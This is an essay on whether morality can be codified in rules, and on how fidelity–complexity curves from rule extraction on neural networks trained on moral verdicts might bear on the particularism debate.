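# What fidelity–complexity curves can show about hidden or absent moral rules

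## Why does it matter whether a network that judges moral cases contains a rule?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether anyone could, even in principle, write morality down as a set of rules. A codification of morality, or of some part of it such as promising, is a finite set of explicit rules that gives the right moral verdict in every case from a description of the case. The uncodifiability thesis is the claim that morality has no codification. Most of its defenders accept particularism, the view that morality does not depend on general principles. The opposing view is called generalism.

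Neural networks give philosophers something new to examine in this old dispute. A network trained on moral verdicts can judge cases it wasn't trained on, although nobody wrote a moral rule into it. Researchers can then build explicit rules that imitate the network and plot how closely the rules match it as their number grows, which gives a fidelity–complexity curve. Understanding what such a curve could show requires knowing what the philosophers disagree about and which part of their dispute a network bears on.

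### A rule that acquires exceptions

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes how a person's verdict on one act changes as more facts come in. The person first judges the act wrong because it broke a promise, then right because breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then wrong again because many more people died as a result. Someone who wanted to keep the rule that breaking a promise is wrong would have to add an exception for saving a life, and then an exception to that exception for cases where saving the life costs more lives.

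Further rewriting may be needed if, for instance, the promise was to do something immoral. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives a similar series for killing, which is wrong except in self-defence, unless the defender overreacts. Particularists suspect that such a series may have no end. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, defines the uncodifiability thesis as the claim that nobody can "finitely or reasonably" detail the exceptions to moral principles. If the exceptions have no finite statement, codification is absent in a strong sense. If they have a finite statement that is hardly shorter than a list of the cases themselves, codification is absent only in a weak sense, though a person looking for a usable moral code would be no better off.

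Examples alone cannot settle the matter, because a generalist can add any exception a critic states to the code. Particularists therefore also appeal to history. Able philosophers have long looked for true moral principles without reaching wide agreement on any, and one explanation is that there are none to find. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this lack of agreement as a reason to doubt that such principles exist until someone produces and justifies a better explanation. One candidate is that a code exists but is too complicated for anyone to have found.

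### Uncodifiability, holism and the good judge

Particularists have defended several claims under the name "particularism", and three of them are easy to confuse. The first, uncodifiability, is that no finite set of exceptionless principles exists. The second, holism about reasons, is that a fact that counts for an act in one context may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The third is that good moral judges do not work by applying principles.

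Holism claims more than that rules have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes two kinds of principle. Under an absolute principle against promise-breaking, every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall. Under a contributory principle, promise-breaking always counts against an act, but the act may still be right because something else outweighs it. Holists reject both kinds. Their favourite illustrations come from outside morality. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but if I have taken a drug that swaps red and blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. The appearance then no longer counts towards believing that the thing is red, whereas a reason that was merely outweighed still would.

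A code could still capture reasons that behave like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the generalists' explanation, which is that the way context switches reasons on and off may itself follow rules. Kant, on one reading, held that the prospect of making someone happy favours an act when the happiness is consistent with his supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative, and otherwise has no weight. A fixed principle then determines when the reason counts. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has defended the most radical form of particularism, answers that under holism any true principle would be a "cosmic accident". That may be a good objection to moral theory as a discipline, but it is a weak argument against codification, because principles that give the right verdict every time form a code even if they do so by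 accident.

Uncodifiability does not require holism either, since a philosopher can hold that reasons always count in the same direction and still offer no code for verdicts. W. D. Ross, whose work in the 1930s inspired and provoked the later particularists, listed a handful of basic duties, among them fidelity to promises, justice and beneficence. He thought each duty always counts, and in the same direction. But he saw no use in trying to formulate exceptionless principles about what a person ought to do overall when duties conflict and, as Furlan describes, left such conflicts to judgement in the particular case.

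The claim that good judges don't need principles bears even less on whether a code exists. Dancy holds that people can mostly be relied on to do right without principles to tell them what to do. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ethics without Principles* quotes this passage in reply to the worry that society needs a simple public code. Even if Dancy is right, a fluent speaker can see that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting any rules, and grammar may still be governed by rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this comparison as a standard generalist reply. Similarly, many utilitarians have long held that the principle of utility explains which acts are right, while advising people not to deliberate with it. A judge who consults no rules may therefore still give verdicts that some finite set of rules would reproduce.

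### McDowell's case against a code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, draws on Aristotle and Wittgenstein to make the classic modern case for uncodifiability. He doubts that a kind person reliably does what kindness requires by deducing it from a universal principle and the facts of the situation. That explanation works only if someone could write the principle down, and McDowell finds it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook would allow this. Aristotle had already held that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. McDowell adds that however subtle the person who drew up the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck that same person as wrong. The person need not have changed their mind, because their view never fitted the formula.

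McDowell considers someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for friends, together with the fact that this friend is in trouble, explains the act, but other concerns might also have applied, and something has to explain why this one prevailed. A ranking of concerns could explain it, or a set of rankings for different types of situation. McDowell denies that anyone could set out such rankings in advance for every predicament life may bring. He argues instead that the virtuous person sees one fact as the salient one, and that we understand the act by coming to share that way of seeing, or at least to comprehend it.

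A generalist will ask what makes the person's verdicts consistent if no principle connects them. McDowell thinks this question rests on a prejudice about rationality, and he uses Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following to remove it. Suppose a pupil learns to "add 2" and writes 2, 4, 6, 8. We have only observed a finite part of the series, which is compatible with the pupil writing 1004 and 1008 after 1000 and sincerely believing that this is the same thing as before. The evidence therefore can't establish that the pupil has a mental mechanism that will always produce the correct numbers, and assuming one adds nothing to our confidence that the pupil will continue correctly. That confidence rests on shared human responses, including a shared sense of which things are similar. McDowell argues that if even arithmetic depends on such responses, moral judgement is no less rational for depending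 on them openly.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thines that consistency requires a statable rule, but a much weaker argument that no code exists. "Add 2" is plainly a rule, as McDowell accepts, so reflections that apply equally to arithmetic and to kindness cannot show that kindness lacks one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument would make particularism true wherever people apply concepts or reason at all, and that Kantians would have no reason to worry if the categorical imperative turned out to have the standing of a basic law of logic. Support for uncodifiability in particular comes from the prediction that every code will sooner or later give a wrong verdict. McDowell thinks this should be obvious to an unprejudiced eye, but it is a prediction about cases, and nobody has tested it on all of them.

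### The argument from learning

Generalists argue from the same finite learner to the opposite conclusion. Jackson, Pettit and Smith begin with supervenience, the premise, which almost everyone accepts, that two situations cannot differ morally without also differing in some natural (non-moral) way. Let N₁ be a complete natural description of one situation in which an act is right, N₂ a description of another, and so on. Supervenience guarantees that an act is right whenever its situation fits any of these descriptions. This gives a true universal statement of the form "for all x, if x is N then x is right", where N stands for "N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or ...".

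This does not yet establish generalism, because both sides agree that such a huge disjunction, full of irrelevant detail, explains nothing and should not be called a moral principle. Jackson, Pettit and Smith then argue from how people learn moral words. People meet a limited number of examples of right and wrong acts, yet they apply the words to new cases, mostly competently. They cannot have learned the disjunction item by item, since it may be infinite. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the situations it lists must share a pattern that learners have picked up, and that a statement connecting this pattern with rightness is a moral principle. They allow that the pattern may be very complex, and even disjunctive, which leaves open when a long string of alternatives amounts to a rule.

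Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, collects several objections to this argument, and Jay Garfield's matters most here. Garfield argued that a pattern must be short and clear for creatures with our limited minds to learn it, which makes it puzzling that nobody has managed to state it. The generalist can answer that people may grasp a pattern they are unable to articulate. Tsu replies that the generalist must then explain how anyone grasps a pattern that is both complex and unstated, and that doubt is reasonable without that explanation.

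Some critics of a related generalist argument hold that human moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that may fail in completely new circumstances. If they are right, successful learning is evidence of a pattern across familiar cases, but it is little evidence about whether a code covers every possible case.

McDowell had anticipated the appeal to learning and thought that it made the mystery worse. A pupil hears what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, and can then go on alone. This is remarkable, but he argues that it is at least as remarkable if we suppose that the pupil has somehow worked out a universal formula from such sparse teaching. He prefers to say that, against a background of common human nature, the teaching changes a person's sensitivity to similarities between situations. That describes the result of learning but not a process that could produce it without a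 formula, and for that we have to look to Dancy.

### Dancy's reply, and what a trained network is

Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, argues that people's ability to learn the difference between right and wrong does not prove that right acts share a common pattern. One alternative he offers is the prototype theory of concepts, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. On this theory, people learn the word "bird" by picking up features typical of birds, such as flying and having feathers and wings. A penguin does not fly, but it has enough of the other features to count. Dancy suggests that people likewise learn what is typical of right acts and classify an unusual act by whether it has enough of those features, even if no single feature is common to all right acts.

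The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether "right" really resembles "bird" in this respect, and leaves the question open. The comparison has two further difficulties. If "enough" means that the typical features add up to some fixed total, then the list of features, their weights and the total together form a finite and fairly compact rule. Dancy can escape this by letting each feature's contribution vary with context, as holism requires, but then the prototype no longer explains how the learner gets from old cases to new ones. The bird example also supports him less than it seems to. All living birds descend from one ancestral species that has no other living descendants. Children learn the word without knowing this, so a learner can use typical features to apply a word competently even when the things it applies to share a property the learner has never heard of.

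Dancy's other model is the neural network, a program that takes in a case described as numbers and computes a verdict by repeatedly multiplying and adding, using many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure compares the network's verdicts with the verdicts supplied for example cases and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network can give verdicts on cases that were not among the examples.

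At no stage does anyone supply a moral rule, and this is the attraction for particularists. Here, it seems, is a learner that goes from finitely many instances to new cases without principles. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, used small networks of his own to cast doubt on the suggestion. The difficulty is visible even in a network far smaller than his. Describe each act by three numbers, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no: P for whether it breaks a promise, L for whether it saves a life, M for whether it costs more lives than it saves. Let a single artificial neuron compute

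score = 2P − L + M

and return "wrong" whenever the score is 2 or more. A broken promise by itself scores 2, which is wrong. If breaking it saves a life the score falls to 1, and the act is not wrong. If more lives are then lost the score returns to 2, and the act is wrong again. A broken promise that saves nobody and costs lives scores 3. Where no promise is broken the score never exceeds 1. These are exactly the verdicts of the rewritten rule about promises, with its exception and its exception to the exception, although the word "unless" appears nowhere in the weights.

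Training could arrive at those three weights from examples alone, so the absence of a rule from the teaching is no evidence that the finished network lacks one. A reader can recover the rule from three weights by trying the eight possible cases, but no one can do this by inspection when a network has millions of weights and its inputs encode whole paragraphs of text. Such a network might contain a rule that nobody has stated or can read, which would be an opaque codification. Another network, also trained on examples, might do equally well on new cases by measuring how closely each one resembles thousands of earlier cases, in a way that has no statement much shorter than the list of those cases. Dancy's reply shows at most that learning does not require a rule in the teaching. His disagreement with Jackson, Pettit and Smith is about a separate question, whether a rule is there after the learning.

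The contents of the network matter to the philosophical dispute because reflection on moral concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, seems unable to settle whether the acts we call right share a describable pattern. A researcher looking for a rule can test a trained network on as many cases as desired and examine every weight in it, which nobody can do with McDowell's kind person. A network trained on people's verdicts inherits their mistakes, so a rule found inside it would codify those verdicts, which may not be the right ones. Still, finding one would show that at least one kind of case-by-case judgement had a rule behind it that nobody taught.

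Researchers look for such a code through rule extraction, which means building explicit rules that imitate a trained network. If they keep adding rules and the list still disagrees with the network in too many cases, the attempt has failed. There are three possible explanations for this failure.

The rule may be too long to be surveyable. A rule is surveyable if it is short and simple enough for a person to grasp and reason with consciously. Limits on length and complexity are central to Guarini's account of moral standards. If the rule is too long, the generalists are right that a code exists, but people can't use it when they deliberate.

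The method may have missed a rule that the network contains, perhaps a short one. If the extraction procedure's only terms are whether lives were lost and whether lives were saved, it cannot express "more lives lost than saved" and will produce many special cases instead.

The network may instead contain no rule, in which case no code much shorter than the cases would reproduce its verdicts. We would expect this if it had learned from people whose judgement is as McDowell describes it.

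## How is a fidelity–complexity curve made, and what shapes can it take?

A set of extracted rules might disagree with a network in one case out of ten because the network's rule is too long for the set to express, because the extraction method missed the rule, or because there is no rule. Researchers can't tell which from the disagreement rate alone. They learn more by comparing many such imitations of the network, called surrogates, from very small to very large.

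### From cases to a curve

The researcher starts with a collection of cases, such as several thousand short accounts of broken promises, then runs the network on each case and records its verdicts. These verdicts are the target for the surrogates.

The rules also need a set of features to refer to. A network that reads text takes in long strings of numbers that mean nothing to a person. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, distinguish such technical attributes from interpreted attributes, which people can perceive and name. In their example, a program classifies images. Rules about the colours of single pixels will either match the program badly or be almost as complicated as the program itself. Rules about shapes and objects can be simpler, because they don't have to describe how the shapes are recognised. For moral cases, someone has to turn each account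 into features such as "breaks a promise" before any readable rule can apply to it.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes several forms the rules can take. In a rule set, the order does not matter, and a case counts as wrong if it satisfies at least one rule. A rule list has the form "if ..., else if ..., else ...", so an exception can come before the rule it limits. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and each path from the top to an end point, or leaf, amounts to one rule.

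The researcher then fits surrogates of increasing size to some of the cases and scores each one on the remaining, held-out cases. Held-out cases are necessary because a surrogate that only listed the fitted cases and their verdicts would score 100% on the fitted cases. Finally, the researcher plots the best score at each size.

We can make a curve by hand for the one-neuron promise network, which returns "wrong" whenever 2P − L + M is at least 2. It has only eight possible inputs, so we can score every surrogate on all of them, weighting them equally. An empty rule set, which labels nothing wrong, matches the network on five of the eight (62.5%). The best single rule, "breaking a promise is wrong", matches it on seven (87.5%) and fails only where breaking the promise saves a life and doesn't cause more deaths than it prevents. Two rules together match it on all eight: an act is wrong if it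 breaks a promise and saves no life, or if it breaks a promise and causes more deaths than it prevents.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

Write f(x) for the network's verdict on case x and g(x) for the surrogate's. Over n held-out cases,

fidelity = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n.

Accuracy has the same formula, with the correct answer in place of f(x). In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik measured both for a surrogate of a network that diagnosed heart disease. The surrogate agreed with the network on 94.1% of the test patients but diagnosed only 81.8% correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network.

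A surrogate can even match a network closely and still miss what the network learned. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the real costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in the real costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to those costs accounted for 78%. The network's advantage lay in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed. A surrogate for a moral network could likewise agree with it on nearly every case and still fail on the hard ones, where the network's verdicts are most interesting.

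### Querying the network: TREPAN

Some extraction methods examine the network's internal workings. Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, instead grows a decision tree by running cases through the network and recording the outputs.

The tree starts as a single leaf. At each step TREPAN expands the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. The next question therefore goes where it could remove the most disagreement. To choose the question, TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases that fit all the answers on the path to that leaf. If the training data hold too few, it generates new ones and has the network classify them. Ordinary tree-learning programs cannot do this, and they choose their lowest questions on very few examples.

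TREPAN's questions can also take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", for example at least two of "breaks a promise", "harms someone" and "lacks consent". Expressing that question would take three plain "and" rules of two conditions each. The tree stops growing when nearly all the cases at each leaf appear to have the same verdict, or when it reaches a size limit. Craven and Shavlik allowed up to 15 questions, and on four tasks their trees used 9 to 12 on average, with fidelities between 85.7% and 95.9%. Raising the limit step by step would trace a curve.

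### Taking the network apart: NN2Rules

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) derives rules from a network's weights. The method relies on a common type of artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Within any group of cases where the total stays on one side of zero, the neuron's output is a linear formula. The method finds these groups for each neuron in the first layer, combines them to find the groups for the next layer, and continues to the final verdict.

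Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). The network has two inner neurons, which both output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for any other tomato. The final neuron adds the two outputs, subtracts 1 and returns "ripe" if the result is not negative. The method therefore produces two rules, "red and medium" and "red and big", and classifies every other tomato as unripe.

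Because the complete list of rules follows from the weights, it agrees with the network on every possible case. It can be very long, partly because the method takes the features in a fixed order, which can break one rule into several longer ones. Lal and Mithal applied the method to small networks, with two inner layers of six and three neurons, on four public data sets. They also kept a shorter list of only the rules that applied to at least one training case.

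| Data set and question | Full list | Shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Distinct positive training cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income: does this person earn over $50,000? | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 1,793 |
| Contraception: does this woman use it? | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 344 |
| Nursery: is this child admitted? | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 6,663 |
| Cars: is this car acceptable? | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 414 |

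Lal and Mithal then plotted fidelity against the percentage of the full rule list used, starting with the rules that covered the most training cases. They found that "the first few rules capture most of the fidelity". The curve was steepest for Adult Income, followed by Contraception, Nursery and Cars.

This finding needs some care because the steepest curve belongs to the least surveyable list. A fifth of the Adult Income list is about 2,560 rules, whereas a fifth of the Nursery list is 56. The curves also start well above zero, since an empty list classifies every case as negative and so matches the network wherever the network does the same. The full Adult Income list is about seven times as long as a list of the distinct positive cases in the training data, and most of its rules concern combinations of features that nobody in that data had. Whether those rules count as part of the network's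 rule or as irrelevant detail depends on which cases a code has to cover.

### Rules, conditions or bits

Renftle and colleagues point out that a model's complexity has no universal definition. The choice of definition can change the shape of a curve. In the promise example, fidelity climbs with each added rule, from 62.5% to 87.5% to 100%. If we count conditions instead, one condition ("breaks a promise") gives 87.5%, and no rule set with two or three conditions does better. Fidelity reaches 100% only with four conditions. A researcher who stopped at three conditions would report a plateau, although the rule sets are the same ones that showed a steady climb when we counted rules.

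Changing the measure of complexity can also bend a straight line. Suppose ten rules each add four percentage points of fidelity, but the first has one condition, the second has two, and so on up to ten. Fidelity rises in a straight line when plotted against the number of rules, but flattens into a long tail when plotted against the number of conditions, because the first five rules contain 15 conditions and the last five contain 40.

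The choice of complexity measure can also reverse a comparison between methods. Craven and Shavlik ran two ordinary tree-learning programs on a DNA task. One produced trees with an average of 155 questions, each about a single feature. The other used "m of n" questions and needed only 66, but those questions listed about 455 feature values.

Counting bits, the units of computer storage, also accounts for how many features the vocabulary contains. A condition that names one of three features and says whether it is present takes about 2.6 bits, while the same kind of condition takes about 11 bits when there are a thousand features to choose from. Bits are the natural measure for compression theory, which concerns how short a description of the verdicts can be.

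Whatever unit of complexity they use, researchers have to measure each finished surrogate, because surrogates built under the same limit can differ in size. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) applied one complexity limit to several methods for imitating random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. On classification tasks, the most compact method used two to five decisions and the least compact used 25 to 76.

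### The best surrogate found

In practice, a curve shows the best fidelity that somebody found at each size, although it is meant to show the best possible. Most tree-learning programs are greedy, meaning they choose each question for its immediate benefit and never go back to change it. Vidal and Ferry report that, in several studies, searching for the best whole tree improved accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points. But exact searches take a lot of computation, and one well-known method for rule lists works only with a small number of features.

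Differences between extraction methods can be much larger. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compared two methods on a network that sorts scientific papers by topic. One reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules and the other 78.6% with 318, although both used trees of the same maximum depth. If only the weaker method had existed, its result would have looked like evidence that the network had no compact rule. Apart from sampling error, a measured curve is therefore a lower bound on the true curve, which may be higher because the method may have missed a better short rule.

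### Narrowing the region

A surrogate can imitate the network on only some cases. In the promise example, one rule with one condition is perfect for acts that save no life. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call the size of the region a surrogate has to handle "coverage". A smaller region usually contains a simpler piece of the boundary between the network's verdicts, so a surrogate of the same size can follow it more closely, or a smaller one can follow it equally well. Reducing coverage therefore usually moves the whole fidelity–complexity curve upwards.

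Poyiadzi and colleagues picked one case, drew spheres of different sizes around it and fitted a simple surrogate inside each. The surrogates generally agreed more closely with the network as the spheres shrank. In one experiment, a feature counted towards a verdict in the largest sphere but against it in the smaller ones. A short rule for a narrow class of moral cases could similarly be misleading about the wider domain.

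The improvement also has limits. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted local surrogates to increasingly deep networks. The fidelity of linear surrogates fell steeply, and that of ordinary decision trees levelled off or dropped once the network had two or three layers. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting how the region was defined and what share of test cases the local surrogates fit acceptably. The region matters as much as the fidelity for a philosopher, because codifying the morality of promising is a much smaller achievement than codifying morality as a whole.

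### The ceiling and completeness

How good a fidelity of 90% is depends on the highest fidelity any surrogate could reach. This ceiling is 100% if the network always returns the same verdict for the same input and the rules can use everything in that input. It is lower when the network's verdicts vary from run to run, or when the rules use descriptions that leave out something the network uses. Suppose 100 cases share the description "breaks a promise, saves a life", and the network classifies 80 of them as wrong. A surrogate that uses only this description must give all 100 the same verdict, so it can match the network on at most 80. Over the whole set of cases, the ceiling is the share in which the network's verdict is the most common one for that case's description.

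Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, estimate the ceiling in this way for theories of human behaviour. They build a lookup table that stores the best prediction for each distinct description, and test it on held-out observations. This works only if each description occurs many times. They then define

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

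A surrogate's score is its gain in fidelity over a naive guess, divided by the largest gain available. A surrogate no better than the naive guess scores 0, and one that achieves that largest gain scores 1.

In one application, 179 students stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The naive guess, each lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, in a version with one adjustable number, reduced this only to 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model with four adjustable numbers, reduced it to 67.38, and the lookup table with its 50 entries to 65.58. The two theories were therefore 11% and 95% complete. No rule based only on the prizes and their probabilities could have done much better than 67.38, because students disagreed about the same lotteries. In order of size (1, 4 and 50 numbers),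 the three models form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens just below the ceiling.

A very flexible model can fit almost anything, so high completeness does not show that a model is right. Fudenberg and colleagues could not tell whether prospect theory's high completeness came from being right or from being flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of restrictiveness, which reflects how far a model rules out patterns that people might have shown but did not. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that lowers a theory's score for all the other predictions it would have allowed.

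Completeness also depends on which cases are used. A model of how people play an unfamiliar game was 67% to 68% complete on two collections of games, but 97% complete on games where one move looked much better than the others. Easy moral cases would likewise make a short list of rules look more complete.

### Four shapes

The numbers in the following table are invented. In every row, a surrogate with no rules matches the network in 50% of cases, and the ceiling is 95%.

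| Shape (invented figures) | 0 rules | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | Completeness at 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau at the ceiling | 50% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Plateau below the ceiling | 50% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Long tail | 50% | 65% | 78% | 82% | 85% | 89% | 62% |
| Straight line | 50% | 51% | 59% | 68% | 77% | 95% | 20% |

A plateau at the ceiling suggests that the network contained a compact rule. Ten rules reproduce almost as much of the network's behavior as any set of rules could, and a person could read them. Before the extraction, the codification of the network's verdicts was opaque. This interpretation is provisional because a curve can also flatten when there is no hidden rule.

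When the curve flattens at 80%, the natural reading is that a short rule accounts for most cases and something else decides the rest. Those remaining cases may follow no rule or depend on features missing from the rule vocabulary. If the rules can single out any individual description, a long enough list of rules must eventually reach the fidelity ceiling for those descriptions. In that case, a lasting plateau below the ceiling means that the search stopped finding useful rules, that the gains are too small to see at the list lengths tested, or that the ceiling was estimated from information the rules lack.

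We would expect a long tail if the promise rule kept having exceptions, each rarer than the last. At 100 rules, the long tail is hard to distinguish from the lower plateau (78% against 80%), but it keeps rising. It suggests that codification is absent in the weak sense, because any rule that matched the network would be hardly shorter than a list of cases. It could not establish absence in the strong sense, because a curve with finitely many points cannot show that the exceptions never end. An extraction method that misses a short rule can also produce a long tail.

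Each rule in the straight line covers one case. The row assumes 1,000 equally common descriptions, half of which the network usually calls wrong, so it takes 500 rules, each adding 0.09 percentage points of fidelity. The rules don't compress the cases, and a first reading is that the network has no rule shorter than the list. The line rises only because the same descriptions reappear among the held-out cases. If every held-out description were new, none of the one-case rules would apply, and fidelity would stay at 50% however many there were.

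## When does a finite description count as a moral rule?

A list that states the verdict for every case is a finite set of explicit rules. In one sense, so is a trained network, which consists of finitely many weights and a fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them. Written out, these form a finite text that yields the network's verdict on every case. A critic could therefore object that there is nothing to investigate, because every network contains a codification of its own verdicts, whatever its curve looks like.

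### The trivial codification

The objection is right that a network has a finite description. A network with a billion 16-bit weights fits into two gigabytes. Its verdicts could also be listed in a finite table, though one too long for anyone to write down. If the network accepts accounts of at most 1,000 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible accounts, including nonsense, has 4,699 digits.

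A fidelity–complexity curve can therefore test at most whether a network has a much shorter description, not whether it has a finite one. The table of all possible accounts is a poor standard of comparison because even two gigabytes are negligible beside it, so every network would pass. Comparing the rules with the network's own weights, or with a list of the cases it learned from, is more informative. Fifty readable rules that matched a two-gigabyte network would be a discovery, and compression theory offers a formal measure of its size.

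The objection does not refute the strong form of the uncodifiability thesis. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes the particularist as someone who denies that any finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all the truths about right and wrong. Such a particularist can accept that every network is a finite program and still predict that every network will misjudge some case.

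Berker also distinguishes a function from a formula. A mathematical function is any fixed pairing of inputs with outputs. If the reasons present in a situation determine which acts are right, as particularists usually assume, then a function from reasons to verdicts must exist. Particularists deny only that this function has a finite expression. Their position is coherent if there are infinitely many possible situations, because there are then more ways to assign verdicts to them than there are finite texts. Morality's function may therefore lack a finite expression, unlike a network's function, which its program always expresses.

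A description of a network is thus a codification of morality only if the network's verdicts are right in every case, and a good curve is no evidence that they are. Suppose the neuron in the promise network ignored M, whether the act costs more lives than it saves, and computed 2P − L. It would return "wrong" exactly when an act breaks a promise and saves no life. One rule with two conditions would match it on all eight cases, so the curve would reach 100% with that rule alone. But the network would not return "wrong" when someone breaks a promise to save one life and thereby causes many deaths, even though that act is wrong under the original rule.

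Particularists also have reason to be wary of trivial descriptions. Berker mentions an easy counterexample to holism, which takes the feature "is a lie told in such-and-such a situation" and replaces "such-and-such" with an exhaustive description of one situation. The feature always counts the same way because it can occur in only one situation. To exclude such features, particularists may have to limit their claim to features that someone can specify "in finite or helpful propositional form", as the particularist Margaret Little puts it. A description can be finite without being helpful, so particularists and their opponents both need to say how much a rule must do beyond listing cases.

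### Lists, alternatives and what unites them

Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that the pattern behind our moral words may be a disjunction, a string of alternatives joined by "or". Tsu illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of games. Suppose there are only four games. The first and second share a feature F₁, the second and third share F₂, and the third and fourth share F₃. None of these features is common to all four, and Wittgenstein would say the games have only a family resemblance. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four have the feature "F₁ or F₂ or F₃".

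Tsu distinguishes the feature "F₁ or F₂ or F₃" from the feature of being the first, second, third or fourth game, which no one would deny the games share. The difference matters when someone invents a fifth game. A list of the original four automatically excludes it, whereas "F₁ or F₂ or F₃" classifies it by its features and may do so correctly. Testing surrogates on held-out cases likewise separates those that classify cases by their features from those that only list the original cases.

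Tsu's example of jade is harder for the generalist. People apply the word to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a short description that covers every piece of jade, including undiscovered pieces, but Tsu regards it as trivial. He argues that it would not help the generalist's case to show that all acts of stealing and killing share the property of being either stealing or killing, since this would not codify morality in any robust sense. On his view, particularists need only deny that some natural property unifies the wrong acts.

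This demand differs from Garfield's, which was for a pattern short and clear enough to learn. The description of jade is short and clear but doesn't unify anything. If the rules could mention the minerals, the curve for a network that recognised jade would reach its ceiling after two rules and look just like the curve for a network with a single unifying rule. The curve measures length, so it can't show whether the alternatives have anything in common.

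The distinction matters because a finite code could refute one particularist thesis and leave another intact. Tsu argues that if morality is uncodifiable, then wrong acts have no natural property in common. The converse fails, because jade has no unifying property but can still be defined by a two-line code. Ross's seven basic duties are a similar case within ethics. The philosopher David McNaughton calls such a collection an "unconnected heap of duties", but Ross still counts as a believer in moral principles. As Berker puts the particularist's claim, 7 principles would not be enough, and neither would 27 or 207. A correct code of 207 unconnected principles would refute that claim, but if nothing united the 207, Tsu could still deny that wrong acts have a natural property in common.

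Berker's version is the better test of whether a codification exists, since a codification only has to be finite and right. The number of principles doesn't matter much in itself. Berker notes that anyone with a finite set of principles and rules for settling conflicts between them could combine them all into one master principle. Doing so would leave the total length roughly unchanged.

Whether a string of alternatives looks unified also depends on the language in which it is written. Tsu (2020) argues in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot turn prototypes into disjunctions, because only the most typical members have all of a prototype's features and a disjunction cannot explain why some members are more typical than others. But a concept that applies to anything with at least three of five typical features can be written, using only "and"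 and "or", as a disjunction of ten alternatives that each name three features. Something with all five features satisfies all ten alternatives, something with four satisfies four of them, and something with three satisfies only one, so the disjunction does have degrees. For "at least ten of twenty", the number of alternatives rises to 184,756, although the rule is still a short phrase in a language that includes "at least".

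### Is the missing pattern special to morality?

Even if nobody can find a natural property that unites wrong acts, in any language, this might not reveal much about morality. Little lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as ways of being cruel. She holds that we cannot say what they have in common, or why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Many philosophers explain such examples by saying that evaluative concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things they apply to share no real similarity describable in non-evaluative terms.

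Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that the examples have a more general explanation. They show at most that nobody can specify what counts as cruel without using the word "cruel" or relying on it. The same is true of many words that have nothing to do with value. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms. "Painful" is a psychological word, and specifying what it applies to seems to require understanding it. Biologists classify bodily structures by their roles in development. Such a role can survive the loss of a gene, while removing a particular group of cells may badly disrupt it, so the classification may match no single pattern at the lower level. If shapelessness is this widespread, it doesn't support particularism about morality specifically.

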